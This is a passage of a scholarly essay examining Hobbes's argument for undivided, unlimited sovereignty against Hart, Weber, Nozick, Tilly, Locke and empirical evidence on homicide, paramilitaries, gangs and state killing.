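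Hobbes's sovereign may still appoint generals, judges and tax collectors, provided he can dismiss them. Hobbes holds that if a sovereign signs away one of the essential powers, the grant has no effect unless he also explicitly gives up the sovereignty itself.

In chapter 29, *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes applies this to a government like England's, where one assembly controls the money, one man commands the army, and laws need the agreement of both and of a third body. Hobbes calls this three factions. He compares it to a man he had once seen with another man growing out of his side, and says the comparison would be exact if there had been another on the other side. He had already argued in chapter 16 that where three bodies can each veto the other two, the government will often be "mute" in the cases that matter most, especially in war.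 An assembly that decides by majority vote avoids this problem, which is why Hobbes can accept one as sovereign.

The argument shows convincingly that the powers depend on one another, but not that one holder must have them all. A commander who needs an assembly's money and an assembly that needs his protection both have a reason to bargain. They will go to war only if they disagree about something that both care about more than peace and they have no accepted way to settle it. Hobbes thinks this is bound to happen eventually, but that is a prediction about how people behave, and the interdependence of armies and taxes cannot prove it.

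Hobbes also overstates the importance of the belief he blamed for the English Civil War. He says in chapter 18 that opposing armies can never form without it, but in the Wars of the Roses in fifteenth-century England, the houses of Lancaster and York each claimed the whole crown. Both sides could have agreed with everything Hobbes wrote about the rights of a king and still have fought over who the king was.

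### Why nobody can limit the sovereign

A single holder of all the powers might still be subject to rules. Hobbes's case against this has a simple form in chapter 26. The sovereign makes the laws and can repeal them, so a law that troubles him lasts only as long as he likes, and a man who is bound only to himself is not bound. Somebody else would therefore have to hold him to the rules. Chapter 29 argues that this leads nowhere:

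1. If laws bind the sovereign, there must be a judge above him with power to punish him.
2. That judge is himself either under the laws or not.
3. If he is not, he is the real sovereign, and his power has no limit.
4. If he is, he needs another judge above him, who raises the same question, and so on without end.

The final judge in a state is therefore an unlimited sovereign, and without one nobody can end a dispute. When a king's power is limited, Hobbes concludes that someone else is sovereign. Sparta's kings led its armies, but the magistrates called ephors were sovereign because they could limit the kings. A king elected for life is a minister of the people who will choose his successor. The right to dissolve parliament gives an English king control over it, including over its attempts to control him. Hobbes says in chapter 20 that anyone who wants to reduce the sovereign's power must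 subject himself to a greater power.

Hobbes also has practical arguments against limiting the sovereign's power. The Athenians once imposed a single limit on themselves by making it a capital offence to propose another war for the island of Salamis. Solon had to pretend to be mad to raise the subject, and Hobbes thinks that otherwise they would have had an enemy permanently at their gates. A king who accepts limits to win his throne may have to break them in an emergency, and what he does to save the state will then look unjust. Rebels will have a grievance, and foreign governments will be glad to help them, as the French helped the English barons against King John.

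These examples give a ruler good reason not to promise lightly, but they do not show that every limit is fatal, since Athens survived its rule about Salamis. The four steps are meant to establish the stronger claim that a limited sovereign is a contradiction. The nineteenth-century legal theorist John Austin held the same view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* explains that, on this view, a limited sovereign is as incoherent as a square circle. The entry grants the view some surface plausibility for Britain, where lawyers often call Parliament supreme.

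The regress argument leaves out the possibility that two bodies check each other. A court might refuse to apply a legislature's statute, while the legislature can remove a judge for taking bribes. Each has the final say on some matters, and neither is above the other in everything. Hobbes can say that every dispute needs a final judge, but it does not follow that the same judge must be final in every dispute, just as children can each have a mother without all having the same one. His best reply is that the court and the legislature will quarrel over which of them should decide a question. They may, but that reply relies on his prediction that divided powers end in war, which the regress does not support.

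### Hart's reply: rules without a commander

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked the first step. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a king, Rex, whose people regularly obey him. When Rex dies, his son Rex II issues an order. Nobody has obeyed Rex II before, so if law is whatever a habitually obeyed commander orders, his first order is not yet law. In most monarchies it would be law at once, because the people already accept a rule that the eldest son succeeds. Hart says that a group has a rule rather than just a habit when its members treat a pattern of behaviour as a standard and think it right to criticise anyone who departs from it, as chess players do with the way the queen moves.

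Old statutes are hard to explain if law is the sovereign's command. In 1944 an English court convicted a woman of fortune-telling under the Witchcraft Act of 1735, although no one still obeyed George II, who was king when it passed. Hobbes answers that the legislator is the person by whose authority a law now continues, so the present sovereign adopts an old law by not repealing it. Hart replies that courts distinguish old statutes that Parliament has repealed from those it has not before the present sovereign has shown any wish about the case, and that they do this by applying a rule about what counts as law.

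A foundational rule of this kind can contain limits. Suppose the rule that gives Rex his authority bars him from providing for imprisonment without trial. If he tries, the courts treat his order as void. He has disobeyed nobody and committed no offence, just as a man who forgets to have his will witnessed has broken no law and has merely failed to make a will. So a legal limit does not require a superior who punishes. *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* states the regress in terms of laws, where each legislature gets its authority from a further law that some legislature must have made. It explains that for Hart the regress stops at a "rule of recognition", the accepted rule that identifies which other rules are law.

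Hart's main target was Austin's theory of habitual obedience. Hobbes is less vulnerable to his objection because Hobbes's sovereign has a right to be obeyed as well as subjects who habitually obey. But Hobbes still needs rules of the same kind. He says in chapter 19 that a dying king may name his heir in a will, and that custom decides if there is no will. The heir becomes king immediately, but the dead king can no longer enforce anything, and the new king has force only if his father's soldiers accept that the will counts. An assembly depends on rules even more, since it cannot command anything until people agree on who its members are and how many votes make a decision.

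A Hobbesian can answer that rules need interpreting. In chapter 26, Hobbes warns that whoever interprets a law can change its meaning and so become the legislator. In 1642 the King and the Houses both appealed to the old law of the kingdom, but this did not make the men of Leicestershire any safer. Hart accepts that a people may stop agreeing on its basic rule, and that for a time it may be unclear whether this has happened. He also thinks that in a modern state it is mostly judges and other officials who have to accept the rule, while ordinary people go along with the results. He thus shows that a government can be under law with no commander above it. But no definition of law can settle whether a limit will hold when the ruler has the army on his side.

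*Law Is the Command of the Sovereign* (Morrison 2016) defends the older view in its title against Hart, arguing that even contract law is ultimately a set of commands backed by force. This may well be right about law, but the force consists of people, who must decide whose commands to carry out. Jean Hampton argued against Hobbes that a ruler has power only as long as enough people keep up a convention of obeying him, and in later work she added that the convention can include rules for replacing him. Hobbes partly admits that the ruler's power depends on his subjects when he writes that the sovereign acts through the strength of all of them, united in him. If their cooperation makes him powerful, they can in principle set terms for it. In practice, each soldier who thinks the ruler has broken the terms must guess whether the others think so too, and a ruler who can keep them unsure of this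 may be safe for a long time.

Some scholars now read Hobbes as closer to Hart than his reputation suggests. Vatter's *On David Dyzenhaus* describes Dyzenhaus's long effort to turn Hobbes from the theorist of absolutism into the father of the modern rule of law. Chapter 26 gives that reading some support. Hobbes insists that a command is not law until subjects have the means of knowing it, and he calls it a plain condemnation of the innocent when a court takes the goods of a man it has just acquitted. These requirements restrain judges, but subjects have no remedy if the sovereign violates them, since he appoints the judges and can change the law.

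### Divided governments that last

Hobbes expected people to object that no subjects had ever acknowledged a power as great as he described. He answered by asking what kingdom had long been free of civil war, and claimed that in long-lived commonwealths the subjects never disputed the sovereign power.

Even Rome, Hobbes's favourite example of the danger of divided power, fits his argument awkwardly. He blames its civil wars on neither the senate nor the people claiming the whole power, and begins his account with Tiberius Gracchus, who died in 133 BC. By the traditional dating, the republic was then more than 370 years old. The United States has divided its powers among a president, a congress, courts and states since 1789, and has had one civil war.

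The American Civil War gives Hobbes his best modern evidence. The Constitution did not say whether a state could leave the Union. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the Supreme Court tried to settle the status of slavery in the western territories and made the quarrel worse. Control of the militia was also divided, since Congress could provide for calling it out but the states trained it and appointed its officers. When Abraham Lincoln called for 75,000 militiamen in April 1861, after the attack on Fort Sumter, the governors of six slave states refused to send any. A young man in Virginia that month was in much the same position as one in Leicestershire in 1642, with two authorities claiming his obedience. A Hobbesian can add that the dispute about secession ended only when one side won, and that the Supreme Court declared secession unlawful in 1869, four years after the army had settled the question.

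But an undivided government probably would not have kept the peace. The two sides were fighting about slavery, and a single sovereign would have had to decide for one of them and then face the other. During the same years, the Qing emperor of China, who shared his powers with no parliament, was fighting the Taiping rebels in a civil war that killed many millions. Hobbes might say that the emperor had governed doctrine badly, since the Taiping were a religious movement. But if he can blame bad government whenever an undivided state collapses, no collapse could count against his theory. The American victors also kept their government divided between president, Congress, courts and states, and the country has not had another civil war in more than 160 years.

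A Hobbesian could try to find an undivided sovereign behind the American arrangement, as Austin did. He placed sovereignty in the citizens who elect the state legislatures, because together they could change the Constitution. But an amendment ordinarily needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so a minority can block it, and no amendment can take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. By Hobbes's test in chapter 16, a body is unfit to govern if a few members can stop it from acting. The states ratified no amendment between 1804 and 1865, when one might have mattered most. So either a state can last for generations under a sovereign that hardly ever acts, or the United States has lasted that long without a sovereign of Hobbes's kind.

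## What a monopoly of force is and whether it reduces violence

The United States has a monopoly of force in Max Weber's sense, though it may have no sovereign of Hobbes's kind. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) defined the modern state as a community that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a territory. He defined the state by its means rather than its aims because, he argued, states have taken on almost every task and share all of them with other organisations.

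The definition gives the monopoly to a community, so it does not require a single commander. It also ties the monopoly to a territory, whereas a church or a clan may claim authority over its members wherever they live. The state's claim to the monopoly has to succeed, but it can succeed even though some people use force illegally, as they do in every state. A mugger does not challenge the claim, because he breaks the law without claiming any right to do so. A militia that runs its own courts does claim a right, and where people accept that right, the state's claim has failed.

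Weber called a state's rule "legitimate" when people accept it as rightful, whether out of custom, devotion to an exceptional leader or belief in legal rules, so even a cruel government can be legitimate in his sense. He did not think force was the state's normal means. A tax office may send letters for years before it sends a bailiff, but people take the letters more seriously because it can send one.

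### Hobbes on punishment

Hobbes never used Weber's phrase, and his version concerns rights instead of beliefs. His subjects lay down their right to use force against one another, while the sovereign keeps his. Chapter 28 of *Leviathan* explains punishment the same way. Hobbes argues that no one can give another person a right to hurt him, because no one can bind himself not to resist violence. Each subject gives up the right to defend others and promises to help the sovereign punish them, but makes no such promise about himself. The sovereign's right to punish must therefore be the right of nature that he, like everyone else, had before there was a state. It was "not given, but left to him", and the subjects strengthened him by laying down their own.

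Notes for a philosophy course at Pomona College object that Hobbes uses "right" in two senses. In the state of nature a right is only a freedom, so a man does no wrong by attacking and his victim does no wrong by fighting back. A court that hangs a thief claims more than a freedom to hang him. Hobbes can say that the thief's neighbours must stand aside because they promised to. But the thief never promised not to resist his own punishment, so he and the sovereign are each free to fight the other, and the sovereign expects to win.

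Punishment is also a problem for the theory of authorization. If a thief is the author of everything the sovereign does, he is the author of his own hanging. *Hobbes on Sovereign Authority* observes that Hobbes both asserts and denies that a man can authorize his own punishment. The notes from Pomona College suggest resolving this by saying that the thief owns the act but did not give permission for it, since the sovereign needed none.

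Hobbes separates punishment from what he calls an act of hostility. Harm counts as punishment only if a public authority inflicts it after judging that the person broke a law, and only if it could make people more obedient. A judge commits an act of hostility if he hangs a man for something that was lawful when he did it, or if he exceeds the penalty set by law. Hobbes adds that punishing an innocent subject is always against the law of nature.

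These standards are strict, but a subject who deliberately denies the sovereign's authority loses the protection they give. He becomes an enemy, and the sovereign may do anything to him and to his descendants down to the fourth generation. No subject can judge the sovereign, so nobody can overrule his decision about who is an enemy.

### Using force, permitting it and owning the means

Weber wrote that people other than officials have a right to use force as far as the state permits it, so a householder who kills an attacker is no exception to the state's monopoly. LibreTexts' *Authority and Legitimate Violence* explains that American law lets civilians use even deadly force to save their own lives or other people's. On Weber's account, the state grants this right and could narrow it. Hobbes, by contrast, thinks that people never gave up the right to defend themselves, so his sovereign can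 never have a complete monopoly of the right to use force.

Armed guards in a shopping centre are consistent with Weber's definition of the state, since the state licenses them and can arrest them if they use more force than it allows. A state can leave much of the use of force to others and still keep its monopoly on permitting it.

Mercenaries are a harder case. The Wagner Group, a Russian private army, fought in Ukraine with the government's money and weapons, although Russian law prohibited mercenaries. In June 2023 its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, turned it against the defence ministry, took over a military headquarters in Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow. He called the column back only after negotiating a deal. Until the revolt, the government had decided whom Wagner fought, but its permission made little difference once Wagner's fighters were willing to act without it.

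Weber's account of how modern states began helps to explain the episode. A feudal vassal brought his own equipment and provisions to his lord's wars, so the lord had to share power with him. Princes gradually took the means of war away from everyone who owned them privately, until no official personally owned the weapons he controlled. A general who resigns today, for example, cannot take his tanks with him. A state that has to rent its means of force, whether regiments or AI systems, depends on the owner's goodwill even if it alone decides what force is permitted.

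Some governments tolerate militias that they have neither hired nor licensed. *The Monopoly of Violence*, by Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos, mentions the Kurdish militia that controlled the streets of Mosul in Iraq while Kurdish parties kept the government in Baghdad in power. It also cites the American South between 1877 and the 1960s, where white politicians kept power by coercing black citizens, and Washington left them alone in return for their votes in Congress. One way to classify such cases is by whether the government could end the arrangement if it wanted to. If it could, it still has the monopoly on permitting force and shares the blame for what the militia does; otherwise, it has no monopoly there.

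A federation divides the command of force among many officials. The United States has roughly 18,000 police forces, and each governor commands a National Guard. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used his Guard to keep nine black students out of a high school in Little Rock, in defiance of a federal court. President Eisenhower took command of the same Guard under federal law and also sent in paratroopers, and the guardsmen obeyed him. The guardsmen received contradictory orders within a few weeks, but unlike the Leicestershire militiamen, they had an accepted rule for deciding whose orders counted. A community can therefore have a monopoly of force without a single permanent commander, as long as the people with the guns accept such a rule.

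### Nozick's protection agencies

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether a monopoly of force could arise without anyone violating anyone else's rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he began with Locke's state of nature and argued as follows:

1. People pay agencies to protect them and to settle their disputes.
2. Clients of two agencies quarrel, and the agencies disagree about who is right. If they fight and one keeps winning, the loser's clients move to the winner. If each wins near its own base, they divide the territory. If neither can win, they agree on a common court to avoid the cost of fighting.
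3. In each case, one agency or one federation of agencies ends up dominant in each area.
4. A few people stay outside and enforce their own rights. The dominant agency may stop them from punishing its clients by unreliable methods, because anyone may resist a procedure that is too likely to punish the innocent.
5. Those people are now worse off, so the agency owes them compensation. The cheapest way to pay it is to protect them too.

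Nozick's minimal state is an agency that protects everyone in its area and stops anyone else from enforcing rights there without its approval.

The main objection, which Murray Rothbard and other anarchists raised in 1977, is that the dominant agency has no right to suppress the others. If a new small agency publishes its rules of evidence and convicts no more innocent people than the dominant agency does, the fourth step does not justify closing it. The dominant agency could then gain a monopoly only by closing it anyway, which would violate rights.

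Nozick's best answer is that the dominant agency may act on its own judgment of which methods are reliable. By the same principle, the small agency may judge the dominant agency's courts unreliable. Nozick accepts this, saying that everyone has the same right to resist unreliable procedures but only the dominant agency is strong enough to enforce its view. But then the dominant agency's monopoly comes from its strength, and the small agency's clients have no duty to accept its verdicts about them. Hobbes's thief is in a similar position, because the sovereign he faces has kept a freedom that everyone once had.

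### Tilly's protection racket

Whereas Nozick described how a state could arise, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) describes how European states did, and compares them to protection rackets "with the advantage of legitimacy". A racketeer charges a shopkeeper for protection from a danger that the racketeer himself creates. Charles Tilly, a sociologist and historian, thought a government does much the same when it taxes people to defend them in wars it has provoked. He thought this comparison fitted the last few centuries of European history better than the idea of a social contract.

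A king who wanted to fight his rivals abroad needed money. To collect it, he had to disarm rivals at home and protect the people who paid him, who would otherwise have had nothing to pay with. Tilly argues that war making, taxation, state making and protection depended on one another in this way, and that this explains the forms European states took.

Tilly's comparison of states to protection rackets undercuts the view that states began by agreement. It is a much weaker objection to Hobbes, who gave a conqueror the same rights as an elected sovereign. A shopkeeper may also be better off with one racketeer than with five, particularly if that one expects to tax him for years, as the economist Mancur Olson later argued. Tilly's history does not settle whether people became safer as their rulers disarmed everyone else.

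### The decline of homicide in Europe

The political scientist Ted Robert Gurr plotted about thirty estimates of English homicide rates between 1200 and 1800 and added London's rates for later years. According to the criminologist Manuel Eisner's 2003 survey, *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, Gurr's curve falls from about 20 killings a year per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to 10 around 1600 and about 1 in the twentieth century. Eisner included many more estimates from across Europe and dates the fall to between the mid-sixteenth and the early twentieth century. HumanProgress quotes some of his figures, including 30 to 60 for the fifteenth-century Netherlands and 150 for fourteenth-century Florence.

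The early figures are rough because many cover a single town or county, where historians often have better records of killings than of population. A town with one killing a year had a rate of 20 per 100,000 if it had 5,000 inhabitants, but 10 if it had 10,000. *Hard numbers*, an article that reassesses the decline, notes that the estimates also depend on courts having recorded killings fairly consistently, even in the centuries before governments compiled statistics. Some of the fall reflects better medicine, since surgeons now save many stabbing victims who would have died in 1400. Even so, the combined effect of these problems would have to be large to produce a fall from 20 to 1.

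The cause is much less certain. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued in 1939 that kings who monopolised force made their nobles give up private fighting, and that the nobles' habit of self-control spread to everyone else. The dates give him some support, since the fall began while kings in much of Europe were strengthening their states. Gurr thought the main cause was a growing cultural sensitivity to violence. On his curve, England's rate had already halved by about 1600, and London had no professional police force until 1829, so fear of the police can hardly explain people's restraint before then. Culture and state power may also have strengthened each other, and because both were growing throughout the four centuries of decline, the curve alone cannot be used to separate their effects. Eisner's project page at the University of Cambridge describes the causes as a matter of continuing controversy.

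### Governments that leave other armed groups in place

Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos argue that an elected government may prefer to leave an armed group in place if the group brings in votes, whereas Hobbes assumed that any ruler would want to be the only one with an army. They tested their argument in Colombia, where right-wing paramilitaries had formed a national federation in 1997 and decided at a secret meeting with politicians in 2001 to influence elections.

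The researchers counted paramilitary attacks per head in each municipality from 1997 to 2001 and compared the worst-affected quarter with the rest. Before 2001, new parties had won about 25% of the senate vote. In the 2002 and 2006 elections, their share rose by about 16 percentage points more in the worst-affected municipalities than elsewhere, and many of these parties had links with the paramilitaries. Adjusting for poverty, earlier political leanings and other local conditions reduced the difference to between 8 and 12 points. President Álvaro Uribe, whose policies the paramilitaries favoured, also did about 11 points better in those municipalities in 2006, relative to the previous president's result in 1998, or 4 to 6 points better after similar adjustments. Paramilitaries tended to persist where they delivered votes to him.

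Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that voters in those places might have come to like the new parties for other reasons, and they do not believe that Uribe had a formal pact with the paramilitaries, 14 of whose leaders he extradited. But other evidence suggests that many votes were not free. In one town a paramilitary leader put the councillors' names in a bag, drew two and said he would kill them if his candidate lost. By May 2009 the authorities had investigated, arrested or convicted almost a third of Colombia's legislators over links with paramilitaries. Elections are supposed to make the people who command force answer to the public, but here an armed group was choosing some of those people.

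Even a government that wants a monopoly of force may not get it by sending more police. *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) studies Medellín, a prosperous Colombian city where about 350 street gangs operate in almost every poor and middle-income neighbourhood. Many of the gangs settle disputes, punish thieves and collect a weekly fee, typically about one dollar per household. In a 2019 survey of nearly 7,000 residents and businesses, people in 31% of these neighbourhoods described the gang as more responsive than the state. Only 46% of respondents thought their neighbourhood would be better off without the gang.

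In 1987 Medellín redrew its internal districts, so that some blocks had to use a more distant police station while blocks across the new border kept the nearer one. Over the next thirty years the city more than doubled its police per head. Blattman and colleagues compared pairs of neighbouring blocks on either side of the new borders. Residents of a block 400 metres closer to the state's offices reported about 11% more help from the state, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 24% more gang rule.

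Gang leaders explained that they make most of their money from drugs and that an orderly street gives the police less reason to come. The extra gang rule did seem to appear mainly near profitable drug markets. In an earlier version of the research, two years of more intensive city services in selected neighbourhoods also failed to reduce gang rule. The researchers had no record of where gangs operated before 1987, and they measured who keeps order rather than how many people die.

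Medellín is a difficult case for Hobbes, because two armed powers have governed the same streets for years without a war between them. But he could point out that the gangs keep order partly because they fear a stronger power. They especially want to avoid murders, which bring in specialised police whom they cannot bribe or frighten. Their customers have hardly any way to complain. Some gangs openly decide disputes in favour of whoever has hired them, and about half of the survey's respondents expected threats or violence if they refused to pay the fee.

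### Killing by governments

The European homicide figures generally exclude deaths in war and killings by governments, so they could fall while the total number of violent deaths rose. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 169 million people outside combat between 1900 and 1987. Given an average world population of about 2.8 billion, that is roughly 70 deaths a year per 100,000 people, more than three times Gurr's homicide rate for medieval England.

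Rummel's total is very uncertain. He took high and low figures from other people's books and chose a value between them, so exaggerated sources pull his estimate up. He attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union. Historians who worked in Soviet archives after 1991 found records of about 800,000 executions and well over 1.5 million deaths in camps under Stalin. Famine killed millions more, but the total is still far below Rummel's. He later raised his world total by half, to about 262 million, largely because he changed his mind about the intentions behind China's famine of 1958 to 1962 and counted its deaths, and because he added some 50 million deaths under colonial rule. Even if the true figure were a quarter of his first total, the rate would still be about 17 per 100,000, close to Gurr's medieval figure.

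Some of these deaths support Hobbes's argument. Governments killed many of the victims in occupied countries or during civil wars, when nobody had an effective monopoly of force. Barbara Harff studied 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997 in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), and found that genocide or political mass killing began during 35 of them. A Hobbesian could fairly say that people are in most danger from a government fighting for its survival.

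In 1937 and 1938, when Stalin's government was not fighting a civil war, its secret police shot about 680,000 people, according to its own records. Moscow set quotas for each region. Hobbes had argued that a ruler will not weaken the subjects on whom his own strength depends, but Stalin had three of his army's five marshals killed in the few years before the German invasion. The police called their victims enemies of the people, and chapter 28 of *Leviathan* leaves enemies without protection.

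Post-war Britain also had a firm monopoly of force, but it did nothing of the kind to its own voters. The European record suggests that a monopoly can help keep people from killing one another, but it does not explain why one government kills its subjects and another does not. Rummel thought that restraint on power explained the difference. He attributed about 138 million of his original 169 million deaths to totalitarian governments and about 2 million, mostly of foreigners, to democracies. The colonial deaths he later added complicate this comparison, since some occurred under governments that answered to voters at home but not to people in the colonies.

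## Who may judge the sovereign: Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau

Rummel's explanation assumes that someone can restrain a government, but Hobbes gave no subject the right to do so. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, however, he lists orders that a subject may refuse without injustice, and he says the duty to obey ends when the sovereign can no longer protect his subjects. Critics have argued since the 1650s that these exceptions let subjects judge their ruler. John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the people that power explicitly.

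### What the subject keeps and what the sovereign owes

According to Hobbes, most of a subject's freedom lies in what the law does not mention, such as the choice of a trade, a home or a diet. The sovereign can reduce this freedom whenever he likes. A subject may sue the sovereign over a debt or a fine, but only before judges the sovereign appoints, and only if the sovereign claims the money under an existing law rather than by virtue of his power.

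The sovereign cannot take away what Hobbes calls the "true liberty" of a subject, because it consists of rights that nobody can give up by covenant. A subject may resist people who come to kill, wound or imprison him. He may disobey an order to maim himself or to go without food or medicine, and he need not confess to a crime unless he is sure of a pardon. In a doctoral thesis, Gutnick Allen (2016) adds that a starving man may steal food if he sincerely believes that he has no other way to survive.

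Military service is less simple. Hobbes reads the words of the covenant narrowly: "by allowing him to kill me, I am not bound to kill myself". A subject must therefore carry out a dangerous or dishonourable order only if refusing would defeat the purpose of the state. A conscript may send a capable substitute, and a man who runs from battle out of fear is a coward but does nothing unjust. A volunteer who has taken the army's money loses the excuse of fear, and everybody must fight when the country's defence needs all who can bear arms. The sovereign may still put a man to death for a refusal that was not unjust.

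In chapter 30, Hobbes also gives the sovereign duties. The sovereign must provide for the people's safety, which includes "all other contentments of life" that they can earn by lawful work. His judges must treat rich and poor alike, because people come to hate great men who escape punishment and may ruin the state in pulling them down. He should tax what people consume, so that a thrifty man does not pay more than an idle one who spends everything. He should support those who cannot work instead of leaving them to charity. He should also make few laws and explain the reasons for them.

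Hobbes says the sovereign must account for his rule to God "and to none but Him". In the Bible, King David sends his soldier Uriah to die and then marries Uriah's widow. Hobbes says that David wronged God but not Uriah, who had given him the right to do as he pleased. Bad rulers may still suffer for it on earth, since Hobbes thought negligent government led to rebellion much as intemperance leads to disease. Gutnick Allen cites Terry Heinrichs's warning that even if a ruler decides not to make his subjects miserable because they might rebel, it does not follow that they would have a right to rebel.

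### The condemned man and the forty rebels

Suppose a court has justly condemned a man for murder, and four guards come to take him to the gallows. As with any punishment, he is free to fight them and they are free to drag him there. His brother may not help him, even if he were innocent, because Hobbes thinks a liberty to defend other people would take away the sovereign's means of protecting anyone. The condemned man's right to resist will almost never save him, and it barely hinders the sovereign, who would have sent guards anyway.

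The guards are a greater danger to the sovereign. By Hobbes's test, a guard who finds the work dishonourable may refuse it if a colleague will do it instead. But if all four refuse and the sovereign can find nobody else, their refusal defeats the purpose of the state, so none of them had the liberty to refuse. Each guard's right therefore depends on what the others will do, which he has to guess. If every guard in the country refuses because he expects someone else to do the job, the sovereign loses his power to punish.

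Suppose that forty men seize an armoury, fail to start a wider revolt and barricade themselves inside, each expecting to hang. Hobbes says that their rising was unjust but that they may now defend one another, because each is only defending his life, "which the guilty man may as well do as the innocent". Anyone offered a pardon loses this liberty, so if the king offers to pardon thirty of them, those thirty must stop fighting and may not help the other ten.

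Hobbes can explain why forty guilty men may defend one another but the condemned man's brother may not defend him. Each of the forty needs the others' help to stay alive, whereas the brother was safe until he intervened. But by this reasoning, a ruler who threatens many people with death at once gives them all a right to fight him together, even if they are all innocent. The people whom Stalin's police shot in 1937 and 1938 could therefore rightly have resisted as a group, though the police arrested most of them separately, so few had companions to fight beside.

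The forty also cannot hold the sovereign to his pardon, because Hobbes's sovereign answers to no subject for breaking his word. If they lay down their arms, they can rely only on his conscience and on his wish that the next rebels will believe him.

### The "Rebel's catechism"

John Bramhall, in *The Catching of Leviathan, or the Great Whale* (1658), quoted Hobbes's passage about the group of rebels and asked why *Leviathan* should not be renamed the "Rebel's catechism". Bramhall was a royalist bishop in exile, and Hobbes had insulted him in print two years earlier, as Jackson (2009) notes in *Castigations of Hobbes's Animadversions and The Catching of Leviathan, 1657–1658*. He was hardly neutral, but he found a real difficulty. Hobbes had written in *De Cive* that nobody is understood to have submitted to a ruler until his own security is provided for. Bramhall argued that this condition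 is worthless if the sovereign decides whether it has been met, because no one can expect a man to judge against himself, and that letting the subject decide is enough by itself to start a civil war.

Bramhall also asked who would dare to call the rebels' acts unlawful if they won. Under Hobbes's theory, uncomfortably, victorious rebels gain the rights of any other conqueror once people submit to them. Bramhall himself thought that a king has a duty to protect his subjects, but that they must obey him even if he fails to do so. "A failing in duty doth not cancel a right", he wrote, and he accused Hobbes of taking his sovereign "for better, but not for worse". Bramhall's view avoids the difficulty, but it requires people to stay loyal to a king who can do nothing for them, and people who obey in order to stay alive, as Hobbes's subjects do, have no reason to accept that.

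In *An Answer to a Book Published by Dr. Bramhall*, Hobbes complained that Bramhall had picked sentences from *Leviathan* and omitted their proofs. The context does support Hobbes on the rebels, since he says plainly that their rising was unjust, but it does not settle who decides whether subjects are safe.

Jean Hampton turned this difficulty into an objection to the whole theory in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). She distinguished agreements in which people permanently surrender their power to a ruler from agreements in which they lend it to him as their agent. Hobbes claims to describe a surrender. But no subject can surrender the right to preserve himself, so each will obey only as long as he judges that obedience serves that end. If enough of them judge otherwise, the ruler loses his power, which they had a right to withdraw. Hampton concluded that such a ruler is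 only his subjects' agent. The private judgment that caused war in the state of nature also survives inside the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some recent commentators consider this part of the theory its Achilles' heel, but questions whether they are right.

Hampton is right that Hobbes cannot take away a subject's judgment about his own survival, but it is less clear that this makes the ruler the subjects' agent. A baker's customers may each stop buying from him, but he does not have to show them his accounts or bake what most of them want. Similarly, each of Hobbes's subjects may stop obeying when his own life is in danger, but he cannot release his neighbour from the duty to obey.

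How much power this gives subjects depends on how much danger they must be in before they may stop obeying. If a man may stop whenever he feels less safe than he would like, the state will not last long. If he may stop only when soldiers are at his door or the king's army has gone, the state can be about as stable as Hobbes wanted, but the right is of little use against a ruler who oppresses people without killing them. Hobbes's wording favours the stricter reading, because he says the obligation lasts while the sovereign "is able to protect" his subjects, and a strong king who neglects his subjects is still able to protect them.

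Sreedhar (2010), in *Is Leviathan a “rebel's catechism”?*, grants that many passages support reading Hobbes as banning all rebellion, but points out that modern readers find such a ban implausible and easily dismiss it. In her book on Hobbes and resistance, she argues that absolute authority does not require unconditional obedience. The right to resist is only a freedom, like the condemned man's, so it does not limit the sovereign's right to kill the man who resists. Subjects give up the rights that peace requires them to give up, and no one could expect a man to give up defending his own life.

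Sreedhar then extends the argument to rebellion, in a passage that Gutnick Allen quotes. If a subject owes no obedience when he judges that the sovereign is failing to protect him, and if joining others to change the government may be his best chance of survival, then people in serious enough danger have a right to rebel. Gutnick Allen objects that rebellion, as Hobbes defines it, means renouncing one's subjection, and nobody can do that by using a subject's rights. The forty men in the armoury remain subjects while they only defend themselves, but they become enemies if they deny the king's authority.

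Gutnick Allen's reading fits Hobbes's definitions better, but it would be hard to apply at the armoury because the men behind the barricade might do the same things in either case. Sreedhar shows that subjects can have rights of resistance under a sovereign with unlimited authority. But when the subject and the sovereign both act within their rights, those rights cannot settle the conflict, so the stronger side wins.

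### Locke: power as a trust

Before Hobbes, many writers had argued that the people as a body could judge a king. The anonymous *Vindiciae, Contra Tyrannos* (1579), a French Protestant work, treated the people as a corporation, meaning a body that can hold rights of its own and act through its officers. It held that a king was greater than any one of his subjects but less than all of them together. Gutnick Allen shows that Henry Parker made the same case for Parliament in 1642, and that Hobbes designed his account of representation partly to defeat it. Hobbes called the theory absurd because, without a sovereign to represent them, the people are not a body that could be greater than a king.

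Locke brought the people back in his *Second Treatise of Government*, which he published in 1689 and had probably written mostly in the years before the revolution of 1688. His argument runs as follows:

1. People belong to God, who made them, so nobody has arbitrary power over his own life. A man may not destroy himself or make himself a slave.
2. Nobody can give away more power than he has, so no agreement can give a ruler arbitrary power over people's lives.
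3. People leave the state of nature in order to be safer, and an absolute ruler would make them less safe.
4. They therefore give a government power only for a purpose, which is to protect their lives, liberty and property. It holds this power as a trust (§149).
5. Rulers who act against the trust forfeit their power, and it returns to the people.
6. The people judge whether their rulers have broken the trust, because whoever appoints a trustee judges how well he has done (§240).

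Locke's claim that nobody can give away arbitrary power over his own life is a weaker reply to Hobbes than it looks. It assumes that God owns people, which many readers will not accept. Hobbes could also say that the sovereign never needed subjects to give him this power, since the sovereign's right to punish does not come from them.

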